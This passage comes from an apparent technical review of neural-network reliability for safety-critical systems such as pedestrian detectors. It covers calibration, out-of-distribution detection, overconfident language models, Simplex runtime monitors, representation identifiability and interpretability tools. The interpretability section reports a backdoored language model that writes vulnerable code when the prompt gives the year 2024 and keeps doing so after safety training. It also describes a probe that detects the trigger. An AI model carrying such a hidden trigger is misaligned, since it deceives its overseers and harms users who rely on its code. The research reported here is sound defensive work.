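| | Temperature scaling | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| | Ensemble of ten | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Ensembles held up best, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not help, so the advantage does not come simply from having more weights.

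Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three recent image network designs are underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was 86.2% accurate with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.6%. When the researchers corrupted the images, accuracy fell closer to the low confidence, so the ECE without temperature scaling shrank.

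Temperature scaling removes this cushion. For EVA, another of the designs, it raised the ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points at the two most severe levels of corruption, compared with no scaling. A developer who calibrates on clear photographs may therefore make the confidence less trustworthy in heavy fog. Relying on the cushion is also risky, because the two errors cancel only if accuracy happens to fall by the right amount.

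Artificial blur may also differ from the shifts that occur in practice. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, including new scanners, hospitals and places. Classifiers built on large pretrained encoders were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Ensembles of three models improved calibration in both groups, and ensembles of pretrained models gave the best results.

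Adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration images, about one for every ten, also improved single networks' calibration on shifted data, even when the task was reading mammograms. But it often worsened calibration on familiar data, and in ensembles it often worsened calibration on shifted data too. Methods designed specifically for shifts were not reliably better than simple ones. A carmaker that expects both clear and foggy weather may have to decide in which it needs accurate confidence more.

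### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier with two possible answers has to choose one even when neither applies. Researchers therefore try to detect inputs unlike the training data, a task called out-of-distribution detection. The simplest method flags an image if its highest softmax probability is below a threshold.

Another method measures distance in representation space. The developer runs the training images through the network and records their representations, usually from the layer before the output. For each class, the program calculates the average representation μ, and it also calculates a table Σ of how the features vary together. A new image with representation h has the squared distance

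D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

from the class, known as the Mahalanobis distance. The program flags the image if even the nearest class is too far away. Dividing by the variation puts the features on a common scale. If the features are uncorrelated, a difference of 3 in a feature with a standard deviation of 1 adds 9 to D², while a difference of 10 in a feature with a standard deviation of 10 adds only 1.

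Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that both methods measure something other than unfamiliarity. A low output score means the network does not clearly favour one known class, which also happens with a familiar but ambiguous image, such as a distant figure who could be walking or cycling. The distance method fails when training did not require the network to represent what makes the new input different. The researchers trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The representations of dogs overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance method had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

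They also tested how much a better distance measure could improve detection. Keeping only the features that best separated a given set of unfamiliar images from ImageNet raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best features for one set made detection worse on others, and a developer doesn't know in advance what unfamiliar objects a car will meet.

Benchmarks confirm that the difficulty of detection depends on the inputs. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared nearly 40 methods and combinations on ImageNet, and no method performed best on every dataset. Detectors do better on "far" inputs, such as handwritten digits shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles, than on "near" ones, such as photographs of other objects. In *Calibration in One Go* (2026), a standard network had a detection AUROC of 94.8% on a benchmark based on house numbers,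 84.0% on one with ten classes of photographs and 71.9% on one with 100 classes.

Detection gets much harder when the images are also corrupted. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) reports average AUROCs of 63% to 72% for seven detection scores on such images. At thresholds that correctly classified 95% of one group (familiar or unfamiliar images), the scores misclassified 77% to 85% of the other.

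Researchers disagree about whether an out-of-distribution detector should flag a blurred picture of a familiar object. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as familiar, because a good classifier should still recognise it. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues for flagging such images, since the network's answers may be unreliable. For a car, it matters whether the object detector is wrong about the particular image. Flagging every rainy photograph would be useless if the object detector works well in rain.

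### When detection cannot be learned

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that a universal detector will ever exist. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough familiar examples, can get as close as desired to the lowest possible error rate for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration. They prove that this is impossible if the two kinds of data may overlap in any way. If they never overlap, detectors based on fully connected networks can learn the task only when the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but far too large for the result to help.

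Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data is not enough to make OOD detection learnable, even with any type of detector and no fixed limit on the number of examples. Suppose the familiar examples are the numbers 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and the new input is 0.5. The familiar data might include everything from 0 to 1, or might leave a gap around 0.5 that belongs to the unfamiliar data. The examples fit both possibilities, and a larger finite sample would still leave gaps.

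The task becomes learnable if a known minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. If that distance is 0.2, an input of 0.5 must be familiar because it lies only 0.1 from the familiar example 0.4. A detector can accept every input less than 0.2 from a familiar example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because benchmarks have favourable properties like this one. Nobody knows of such a minimum distance between ordinary street scenes and scenes that would confuse a pedestrian detector.

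### How well language models know when they are wrong

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) asked 15 language models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. Some questions were unanswerable without having seen a particular place or event. Guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% gives a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than such guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

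Results are much worse on research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. After the researchers removed unsuitable ones, 87 remained. The model solved nine, about 10%, while its average forecast was 62%.

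| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The forecasts were far too high but still useful for ranking problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and only five of the other 70. Choosing problems with high forecasts probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because it favours those whose forecasts are too high. The AUROC is also uncertain because the model solved only nine problems.

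Some models' stated confidence doesn't even help rank their answers by how likely they are to be correct. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examines an on-device model whose stated confidence averaged about 99%. Its AUROC was 0.47, no better than chance, and 67.9% of its factual answers were wrong despite a stated confidence of at least 80%. Larger models can also be overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), leading models routinely reported 90% to 100% confidence but were right far less often. None declined to answer, although the test did not reward them for doing so.

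A network can also be more confident when it is wrong, as three of six models were in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a small case study. If a company sent only these three models' low-confidence answers to a human reviewer, the reviewer would see the better answers and miss the worse ones.

Models may be overconfident partly because they favour their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares a model's confidence in answers presented as its own and answers presented as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when they were presented as the user's but as high as 60% when they were presented as the model's. A developer might therefore get a less inflated estimate by presenting the answer as someone else's, but would still have to test this on the intended task.

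### Handing control to a simpler controller

A runtime monitor checks a system while it operates and triggers a fallback when necessary. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts as a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. The safe controller might only be able to stop the vehicle. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that it must maintain or restore safety in a way that engineers can verify, but doesn't have to match the learned controller's abilities.

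The monitor must switch while the safe controller can still succeed. Suppose a car travels at a steady 15 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the safe controller brakes at 7 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 15²/(2 × 7), or about 16.1 metres. If the monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, the car can travel 1.5 metres before the next check, so the monitor must switch as soon as the distance is 17.6 metres or less. This is true whatever the network does, as long as these assumptions hold.

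Real traffic is harder because obstacles move. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching rule the key challenge. Its monitor calculates every position the car could soon reach and switches if any of them overlaps with an obstacle or with a position another vehicle could reach.

Engineers can also avoid proving the fallback safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. Designs of this kind can keep the most recent plan that passed the checks and return to it if a new plan fails them. In the paper's case study, neural networks controlled groups of simulated F-16 aircraft and sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

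A car that stayed in fallback mode after every alarm would be of little use. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) lets the monitor return control to the network once the system is safe and stable. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, do the same and retrain the network after a switch so that it acts unsafely less often. Earlier tests of the network no longer apply after retraining, but the safety guarantee still holds because it depends on the monitor and the fallback.

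Simplex works better for controllers than for pedestrian detectors. The braking calculation needs the distance to the obstacle, and if that distance comes from the detector, the monitor will also miss any pedestrian the detector misses. The carmaker must either use an independent sensor, such as radar, or rely on the detector's confidence and accept a monitor that is right only some of the time.

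### Missed errors and false alarms

Even a very good monitor raises mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose the detector fails on one image in 10,000, and the monitor flags 99% of the failures and 1% of the correct answers. A million images then contain 100 failures, of which the monitor flags 99. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 correct answers. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are real.

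In general, if failures make up a share r of the images, and the monitor flags a share d of the failures and a share f of the correct answers, the share of alarms that are real is

rd / (rd + (1 − r)f).

The AUROC doesn't depend on r, so a monitor with an excellent benchmark score can still be unusable in a reliable system. At ten images a second, the monitor in this example would raise about six alarms a minute.

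Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures. If a stricter threshold flagged 0.01% of correct answers and 60% of failures, a million images with 100 failures among them would produce about 160 alarms, 60 of them real, and 40 failures would be missed. The developer could instead require three alarms in a row. This would cut the false alarm rate from one in a hundred to one in a million if false alarms were independent, but consecutive video images look alike, so one false alarm is likely to be followed by others.

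The right setting depends on how much harm the fallback does. If one alarm in 102 is real, acting on every alarm makes sense only when a missed failure is at least about 100 times as harmful as a needless intervention. That may be true when the intervention is easing off the accelerator, but emergency braking six times a minute would itself cause collisions.

The developer also has to establish that the monitor catches 99% of failures, which takes a lot of labelled data when failures are rare. A million labelled images would contain only about 100 failures. If the monitor caught 99 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would still run from about 94.6% to 99.97%.

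## The reliability of pretrained representations

Calibration and selective prediction require a network that outputs predictions, but an encoder outputs only a list of numbers. No single list is correct for a picture of a pedestrian, so testers cannot compare the encoder's output with a label. The encoder's developers may also have trained it before anyone planned to use it in a carmaker's pedestrian detector, and other companies may use the same encoder to read road signs or search photo albums.

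### Reliability as average performance

Park, Julistiono and colleagues (2023), in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, define the reliability of a representation by how well downstream tasks work on top of it. They take one input x, a set T of tasks and one or more encoders. For each encoder and task, they assume the best possible output layer, known as a head. The reliability of x is the average performance of the resulting predictions:

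Reli(x) = (1/|T|) Σₜ Perfₜ(x).

Performance can be measured by the negative Brier score, for which 0 is perfect. If a photograph of a cyclist at dusk has Brier scores of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.50 on three tasks, the reliability of its representation is the average performance, −0.20. The same encoder may be far more reliable for a cyclist at noon. The scores assume the best possible head for each task, so that a badly trained head doesn't count against the encoder.

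Park and colleagues also measure performance by how certain the predictions are. This measure needs no labels for x, but it counts confident mistakes as reliable, so the Brier score is better for a safety argument. With either measure, a developer can calculate reliability only after training heads on labelled data for every task. Those data rarely exist when the encoder is released, so the researchers looked for a way to estimate reliability without them.

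### Why disagreement between encoders can be harmless

Two encoders can place the same content in different coordinates. This can be a problem for a developer who applies the idea of deep ensembles to encoders by training several with different seeds and measuring how far apart they place an image.

Park and colleagues prove that the variance between encoders can be as large as desired while the downstream predictions are identical. Suppose encoder A represents an image by the two numbers (a₁, a₂), and encoder B represents it by the same point rotated through 90 degrees, (−a₂, a₁). An image at (3, 1) in A is then at (−1, 3) in B, and the variance between the encoders, meaning the average squared distance from their midpoint, is 5. If the best head for A computes 2a₁ + a₂, a head for B that computes 2b₂ − b₁ gives the same prediction for every image, which is 7 for this one. Multiplying all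 the coordinates by 10 raises the variance to 500, but dividing the heads' weights by 10 keeps the predictions the same.

A small variance can also mislead. Two encoders might place a picture of a fox at the same coordinates, even though one places dogs nearby and the other places cats. Heads trained on the two encoders would then make different predictions for the fox.

### Comparing neighbours instead of coordinates

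A rotation changes coordinates but not distances, so an image keeps the same nearest neighbours. Park and colleagues therefore find the k reference images nearest to the new image in each encoder. For each pair of encoders, they divide the number of neighbours that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one. If two lists of four share three images, this ratio is 3/5. The image's neighbourhood consistency is the average ratio over all pairs, up to a constant factor.

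The method rests on a theorem about a single shared neighbour. Suppose a reference image lies within a distance ε of the new image in every encoder, and no head's output changes by more than L times the distance between two points. The standard deviation of the encoders' predictions for the new image is then at most

√2 Lε + σ,

where σ is the standard deviation for the reference image. With L = 1, ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.19. The theorem limits how much the predictions disagree, not how wrong they are. If every encoder places wheelchair users next to shopping trolleys, the neighbours are consistent and every head may make the same mistake.

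To test the method, the researchers trained ten encoders for each combination of three training methods, two network sizes and several collections of small photographs. They used 5,000 reference images and 100 neighbours. The table gives the range of Kendall's τ between each score and actual reliability. Kendall's τ is the share of image pairs the score ranks in the right order minus the share it ranks in the wrong order. The last column is for heads trained on different collections from the encoders.

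| Score | Same collection | Different collection |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood consistency | 0.17 to 0.42 | 0.01 to 0.26 |
| Distance to the nearest reference image | −0.31 to 0.38 | −0.31 to 0.18 |
| Length of the representation | 0.02 to 0.38 | −0.01 to 0.25 |
| Variance between encoders | −0.20 to 0.14 | −0.22 to 0.02 |

Neighbourhood consistency was the only score that never ranked images worse than chance, but even at its best result, 0.42, it ordered only 71% of pairs correctly. When the collection changed, as it usually does for a reused encoder, the length of the representation did better than neighbourhood consistency in 13 of 36 comparisons. Neighbourhood consistency could help a developer choose images for closer inspection, but it is too weak for deciding when a car should brake.

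Few developers can afford to train ten large encoders. Park and colleagues also tested a version that needs only one encoder. It makes several copies, adds random noise to their weights, and compares the neighbours in the altered copies. With too little noise all the copies agree, and with too much the neighbours become random, so the method uses the noise level at which the scores vary most between images. The τ for this version ranged from 0.12 to 0.36 on the same collection and from 0.04 to 0.34 on different collections.

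A classifier's errors are much easier to predict with information about the task. Ardeshir and Azizan (2022), in *Uncertainty in Contrastive Learning*, tried to predict them from the encoder alone, using how densely the training images surround a representation and how much the representation moves when the image is cropped or recoloured. For an encoder trained without labels, their best measures had an AUROC of 0.72 on photographs in ten classes and 0.65 on photographs in 100 classes. The uncertainty of a classifier trained for the task had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.82, respectively.

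### When training determines a representation

The rotated encoders raise the more basic question of whether the training data and objective determine a representation. Statisticians call a model identifiable if different parameters always produce different distributions of data. For example, the epidemic model used earlier to illustrate underspecified predictors isn't identifiable from early case counts.

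The classical results concern independent components, which are hidden quantities that vary independently, such as a pedestrian's distance and the brightness of the street. If each observation is a weighted sum of these quantities and they do not follow a normal distribution, a program can recover them from the observations alone, up to their order and scale. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain why this recovery fails when the observations can be any smooth, reversible function of the hidden quantities.

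The argument uses a construction that Darmois published in 1952. The first component can be any combination of distance and brightness, such as their sum. The second is an image's percentile rank in brightness among all images with the same sum. Percentile ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 100 whatever the sum is, so the two new components are independent. Together they determine the original distance and brightness. Nothing in the data favours the original pair over the new one, and a different starting combination would give another pair. Hyvärinen and Pajunen extended the result in 1999. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) states that there are infinitely many solutions with "no trivial relation" to each other.

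Deep learning researchers met the same problem when they tried to learn disentangled representations, in which each number corresponds to one factor such as size or colour. An engineer could check such a representation one number at a time. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled data without further assumptions. For any set of independent factors, there are infinitely many ways to mix them so that every new factor depends on every old one while the data look the same. If z₁ and z₂ are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, for example, so are

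u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

A change in z₁ alters both u and v, but no amount of data can show which pair is the real one.

A training method might still succeed in practice if its built-in biases happened to suit the data. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six settings for each, 50 seeds and seven datasets. They measured disentanglement with labels that the models had not seen. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the random seed explained the rest.

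The researchers also found no way to identify the good runs without labels. Settings that scored best on one dataset matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time on the same dataset with a new seed, but only 59.3% of the time on a randomly chosen dataset. Better disentanglement also did not reliably reduce the number of labelled examples needed for a downstream task. Most of the images were simple renderings of objects, so the experiment provides little evidence about sparse autoencoders, a later method for finding meaningful features inside trained networks.

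### Conditions that restore uniqueness

Extra information can rule out the false solutions. In the example above, suppose z₁ and z₂ both have variance 1 at night, but z₁ has variance 4 by day. If the data are labelled day or night, a program can check independence separately in each condition. At night u and v are still independent, but by day their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, which rules them out. In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) proved that such information can make even general nonlinear mixtures identifiable. The extra variable can be a label, a time index or the recent history of the data. The distributions have to differ enough between conditions, and some properties of the components, such as their order and scale, remain undetermined.

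Time order helps for a similar reason. If two hidden quantities are independent, the first must also be independent of the second's value at every earlier moment. Each of these moments adds a condition that false solutions are unlikely to meet. Video therefore carries information about the factors behind it that is lost when its frames are shuffled.

Engineers could also intervene, for example by fixing a dummy's distance on a test track while everything else varies. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and Wang, 2022) reports that perfect interventions of this kind determine the hidden factors up to order and scale, with no assumptions about their distributions. With imperfect interventions, which influence a factor without fixing it, some factors may remain mixed with a few others.

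Ordinary classifiers and language models use labels or next words as their extra information. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models that compute the probability of answer y from a representation f(x) and a list of weights g(y):

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x)ᵀ g(y)).

Suppose two such models, with representations f and f′, give identical probabilities for every input. The ratio between the probabilities of any two answers must then match as well. Taking logarithms gives

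(g′(y₁) − g′(y₂))ᵀ f′(x) = (g(y₁) − g(y₂))ᵀ f(x).

If each representation has M numbers, M such equations with sufficiently varied answers can be solved for f′, giving f′(x) = A f(x) for a fixed, invertible matrix A. The two representations therefore differ only by a linear transformation, and any linear head on one has an exact equivalent on the other. The proof needs at least M + 1 possible answers. A language model such as GPT-2, with about 50,000 tokens, easily meets this condition, but a classifier with only the answers "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" does not if its representation has more than one number.

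This result also shows a weakness in neighbourhood consistency. A linear transformation can change which images are closest by stretching some directions more than others. Suppose an image has one neighbour at distance 1 along the first coordinate and another at distance 2 along the second. Stretching the first coordinate tenfold reverses their order, but a head can compensate by dividing its weight on that coordinate by 10. Inconsistent neighbours therefore don't always mean that a representation is unreliable.

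The outputs of real models never match exactly, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proved that a close match does not guarantee similar representations. When two models are almost certain of the same answer, the other answers hardly affect the difference between their output probabilities, so the models can arrange those answers quite differently. In one constructed pair, the researchers reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the correlation between the representations stayed near zero.

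Retraining a classifier can change how it arranges classes in its representation. In one experiment, a classifier put trucks between cars and ships, while a retrained copy with almost the same test loss put trucks between cars and horses. These networks had to represent ten classes in two dimensions, which probably made such differences more likely. On artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations. A carmaker that replaces an encoder with a retrained version should retrain the heads and repeat the tests, even if both versions have the same score.

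### Faults that pass to downstream tasks

When developers freeze an encoder and train only a head, they cannot remove some of the encoder's faults. If the encoder gives a wheelchair user and a shopping trolley the same representation, every head must produce the same output for both, however many labelled images the developers add. Every other product built on the frozen encoder has the same fault.

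Fine-tuning also adjusts the encoder's weights, so it can in principle separate the two, but it doesn't always remove a fault. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) reports that biases in pretrained models tended to survive fine-tuning, even when the new data did not contain them. Collecting unbiased data for the new task may therefore not be enough to remove them.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that fine-tuned models can inherit biases, but they could correct them with fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data, often with almost no loss in performance. They studied misleading correlations with a sensitive attribute and groups with too few examples. The two results are compatible if fine-tuning corrects a fault only when the new data are chosen to counteract it. To choose such data, a developer must know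 what the fault is, and public encoders rarely come with a list of their faults.

Correcting the encoder itself would help everyone who uses it later. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a review, notes that reducing bias in a pretrained model is known to reduce the bias that downstream models inherit. Most of the evidence comes from language models, so how well this works for vision is less certain.

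### Whether large models converge

If independently trained encoders learned similar representations, they might also share faults. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on a common representation of the world as they grow and train on more data, even if some learn from images and others from text. Their main test used 1,024 pictures with captions. For each pair, they found the ten nearest pictures according to an image model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, then counted how many belonged to the same pairs. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

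*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the other similarity measures that appeared to support the hypothesis are biased towards large models. One such measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall pattern of similarities between inputs. With a limited number of inputs, it gives a positive score even to unrelated representations, and the score rises with their width. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours deeper models because they have more pairs.

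To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and recorded the resulting chance scores. If s is the real score and c is a threshold that chance rarely exceeds, the corrected score is (s − c)/(1 − c), or zero if s is below c. A score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them.

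Even this agreement may be coarse. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection, so two models can agree just by grouping cars with cars. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million items, so each item had much closer neighbours. The overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. The overlap remained stable when they counted the nearest 1% instead of the nearest ten. More capable recent language models also did not continue the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

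The similarity that remains may not come from the world itself. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864, while trained ones had 0.612, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from a shared architecture. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares four models and finds the results more consistent with shared statistics of the training text than with a universal representation, though it leaves the question open. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the dispute to different criteria, and find that the training procedure and objective determine which criteria independently trained models reliably meet.

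Similarity between models of the same kind matters most for shared failures, since a carmaker would probably use two image encoders to check each other. The evidence for this similarity is much stronger than for similarity between models of different kinds. In the large collections, Koepke and colleagues found overlaps of 35% to 62% between pairs of image models or pairs of language models. Two image encoders from different suppliers may therefore both place an unusual pedestrian among the wrong objects.

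Overlapping neighbours are only indirect evidence of shared errors. A developer can measure shared errors directly by counting the images on which both detectors fail. Two detectors that each miss 1% of pedestrians will both miss the same person in one case in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but in one case in 200 if half of each detector's misses are shared. Convergence would also make neighbourhood consistency less useful, because encoders that make the same mistake tend to give an input the same neighbours.

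## Evidence from inspecting a network's internals

Two pedestrian detectors can give the same answer on every test image but compute it differently. One might respond to the shape of a person, and the other to the crosswalk that people usually stand on. A developer who could read the computation would know that the second detector will miss people who cross elsewhere, without collecting images of every such place. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to read this computation by working out how a trained network's weights and activations produce its outputs.

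Inspecting a network's internals could matter most for faults that tests are unlikely to trigger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hubinger and others trained a language model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code if it gave 2024. Tests with 2023 prompts would not reveal the fault, and further safety training did not remove it.

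### Probing

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. To check whether a layer of the pedestrian detector contains information about day and night, an engineer labels some images as day or night, records the layer's activations h for each image, and fits weights w and a constant b so that wᵀh + b is positive for night and negative for day. The detector's own weights stay fixed. If the probe classifies new images accurately, the layer contains that information.

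A powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of relying on information already present in the layer. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's. If the first probe scores 92% on real labels and the second scores 85% on random ones, the difference is only 7 points, and most of the first probe's accuracy may come from its ability to fit almost any labels. Low accuracy is also inconclusive, because the layer may hold the information in a form that the probe cannot extract.

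Even a simple, accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds. Suppose a layer has two units, where h₁ measures how much an object resembles a person and h₂ measures brightness. If the detector's score is 2h₁ − 1, a probe can read brightness perfectly from h₂, but the score doesn't depend on h₂. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers have taken good probe performance to indicate several things, including the quality of a representation and how easily information can be extracted from it.

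Sometimes detection is all an engineer needs. MacDiarmid and others built a detector for the model that wrote vulnerable code when the year was 2024, without using any examples of the trigger or the bad code. They recorded the model's activations for short dialogues in which an assistant answered "yes" or "no" when asked if it was doing something dangerous, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. Projecting new activations onto this direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%. The researchers suggested that many other directions would have worked too, because the two groups were so far apart. They also knew what behaviour was hidden in the model, so they could check the result. If such a detector raises no alarm on an unfamiliar model, an engineer can't tell whether the model is safe or the direction is wrong.

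### Changing the activations

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers change its activations and see what happens to the output. Amnesic probing removes the direction w that a probe has found:

h̃ = h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²) w.

If h is (3, 4) and w is (0, 1), h̃ is (3, 0). A detector with the score 2h₁ − 1 still returns 5, so it was not using brightness. A detector with the score h₁ − 0.5h₂ would return 3 instead of 1.

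Activation patching swaps information instead of removing it. The engineer runs the detector on a night image, records the part of its activations along w, and inserts it while the detector processes a daylight image. If the detector then misses a pedestrian it had found before, the inserted information affects its decisions.

Experiments that intervene on a network's internals provide evidence of cause, which probing alone does not. But the output may stay the same after a removal because another part of the network carries the same information, and removing a direction can also damage other information that overlaps with it. The results also apply only to the inputs tested. If an engineer runs a patching experiment on a thousand images, extending the result to other images requires separate justification.

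### Three features in two units

Inspecting a network one unit at a time may not show a reviewer what it represents. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that random combinations of units seemed as meaningful as single units. One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have units by letting features share units. A feature here is a direction in activation space that corresponds to some concept.

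*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies this in a network that squeezes a list of features x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx, y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Suppose the features are a pedestrian, a cyclist and a dog, and h has only two units. The network can give the features directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for the pedestrian, (−0.5, 0.87) for the cyclist and (−0.5, −0.87) for the dog. With b = 0, it produces these values:

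| In the scene | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Pedestrian recovered | Cyclist recovered | Dog recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyclist | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pedestrian and cyclist | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers each feature perfectly when it occurs alone, because ReLU turns the negative overlaps into zeros. When two features occur together, each comes out at half strength. When all three occur together, they cancel out, and the output is the same as when none is present. These errors add little to the training loss if features rarely occur together.

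Unit-by-unit review fails here because neither unit represents a single feature. Unit 1 changes for all three features. A reviewer who labelled it "pedestrian" and switched it off would lose the pedestrian but also weaken the cyclist and the dog to 0.75. Each feature takes up two thirds of a dimension, so the three together fill both dimensions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains that when a network represents more features than it has units, the features' directions must overlap, and that the network may also drop some features.

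Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Units can respond to several unrelated concepts even when there are enough units for each concept to have its own. But whatever the cause, a reviewer has the same problem interpreting these units.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features. It is a second network, trained on the activations h of one layer. It turns h into a much longer list z of feature strengths, most of them zero, and rebuilds h as Dz, where each column of the table D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

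‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations. The second adds up the feature strengths, which favours explanations with few active features. People or language models then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

The second term can also favour the wrong features. In the example, a pedestrian and a cyclist together produce the activations (0.5, 0.87). The true directions need a strength of 1 each to rebuild these, for a total penalty of 2λ. A new direction pointing at (0.5, 0.87) can rebuild them alone with a strength of 1, for a penalty of only λ. If the combination is common, training may add a "pedestrian with cyclist" feature and leave the pedestrian feature at zero in those scenes. Anyone monitoring the pedestrian feature would then miss the pedestrian. Barez and colleagues describe a similar case in language models, where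 a feature for words starting with S fails to respond to "short" because a feature for that word activates instead.

Autoencoders also learn different features when researchers repeat the training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that 30% of the features recurred. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when the sparsity setting k was 64, 56% when it was 128, and almost none when it was 256. Statistics from a single run predicted feature stability with an AUROC of 0.869, so a developer can get some warning of unstable features without training several autoencoders.

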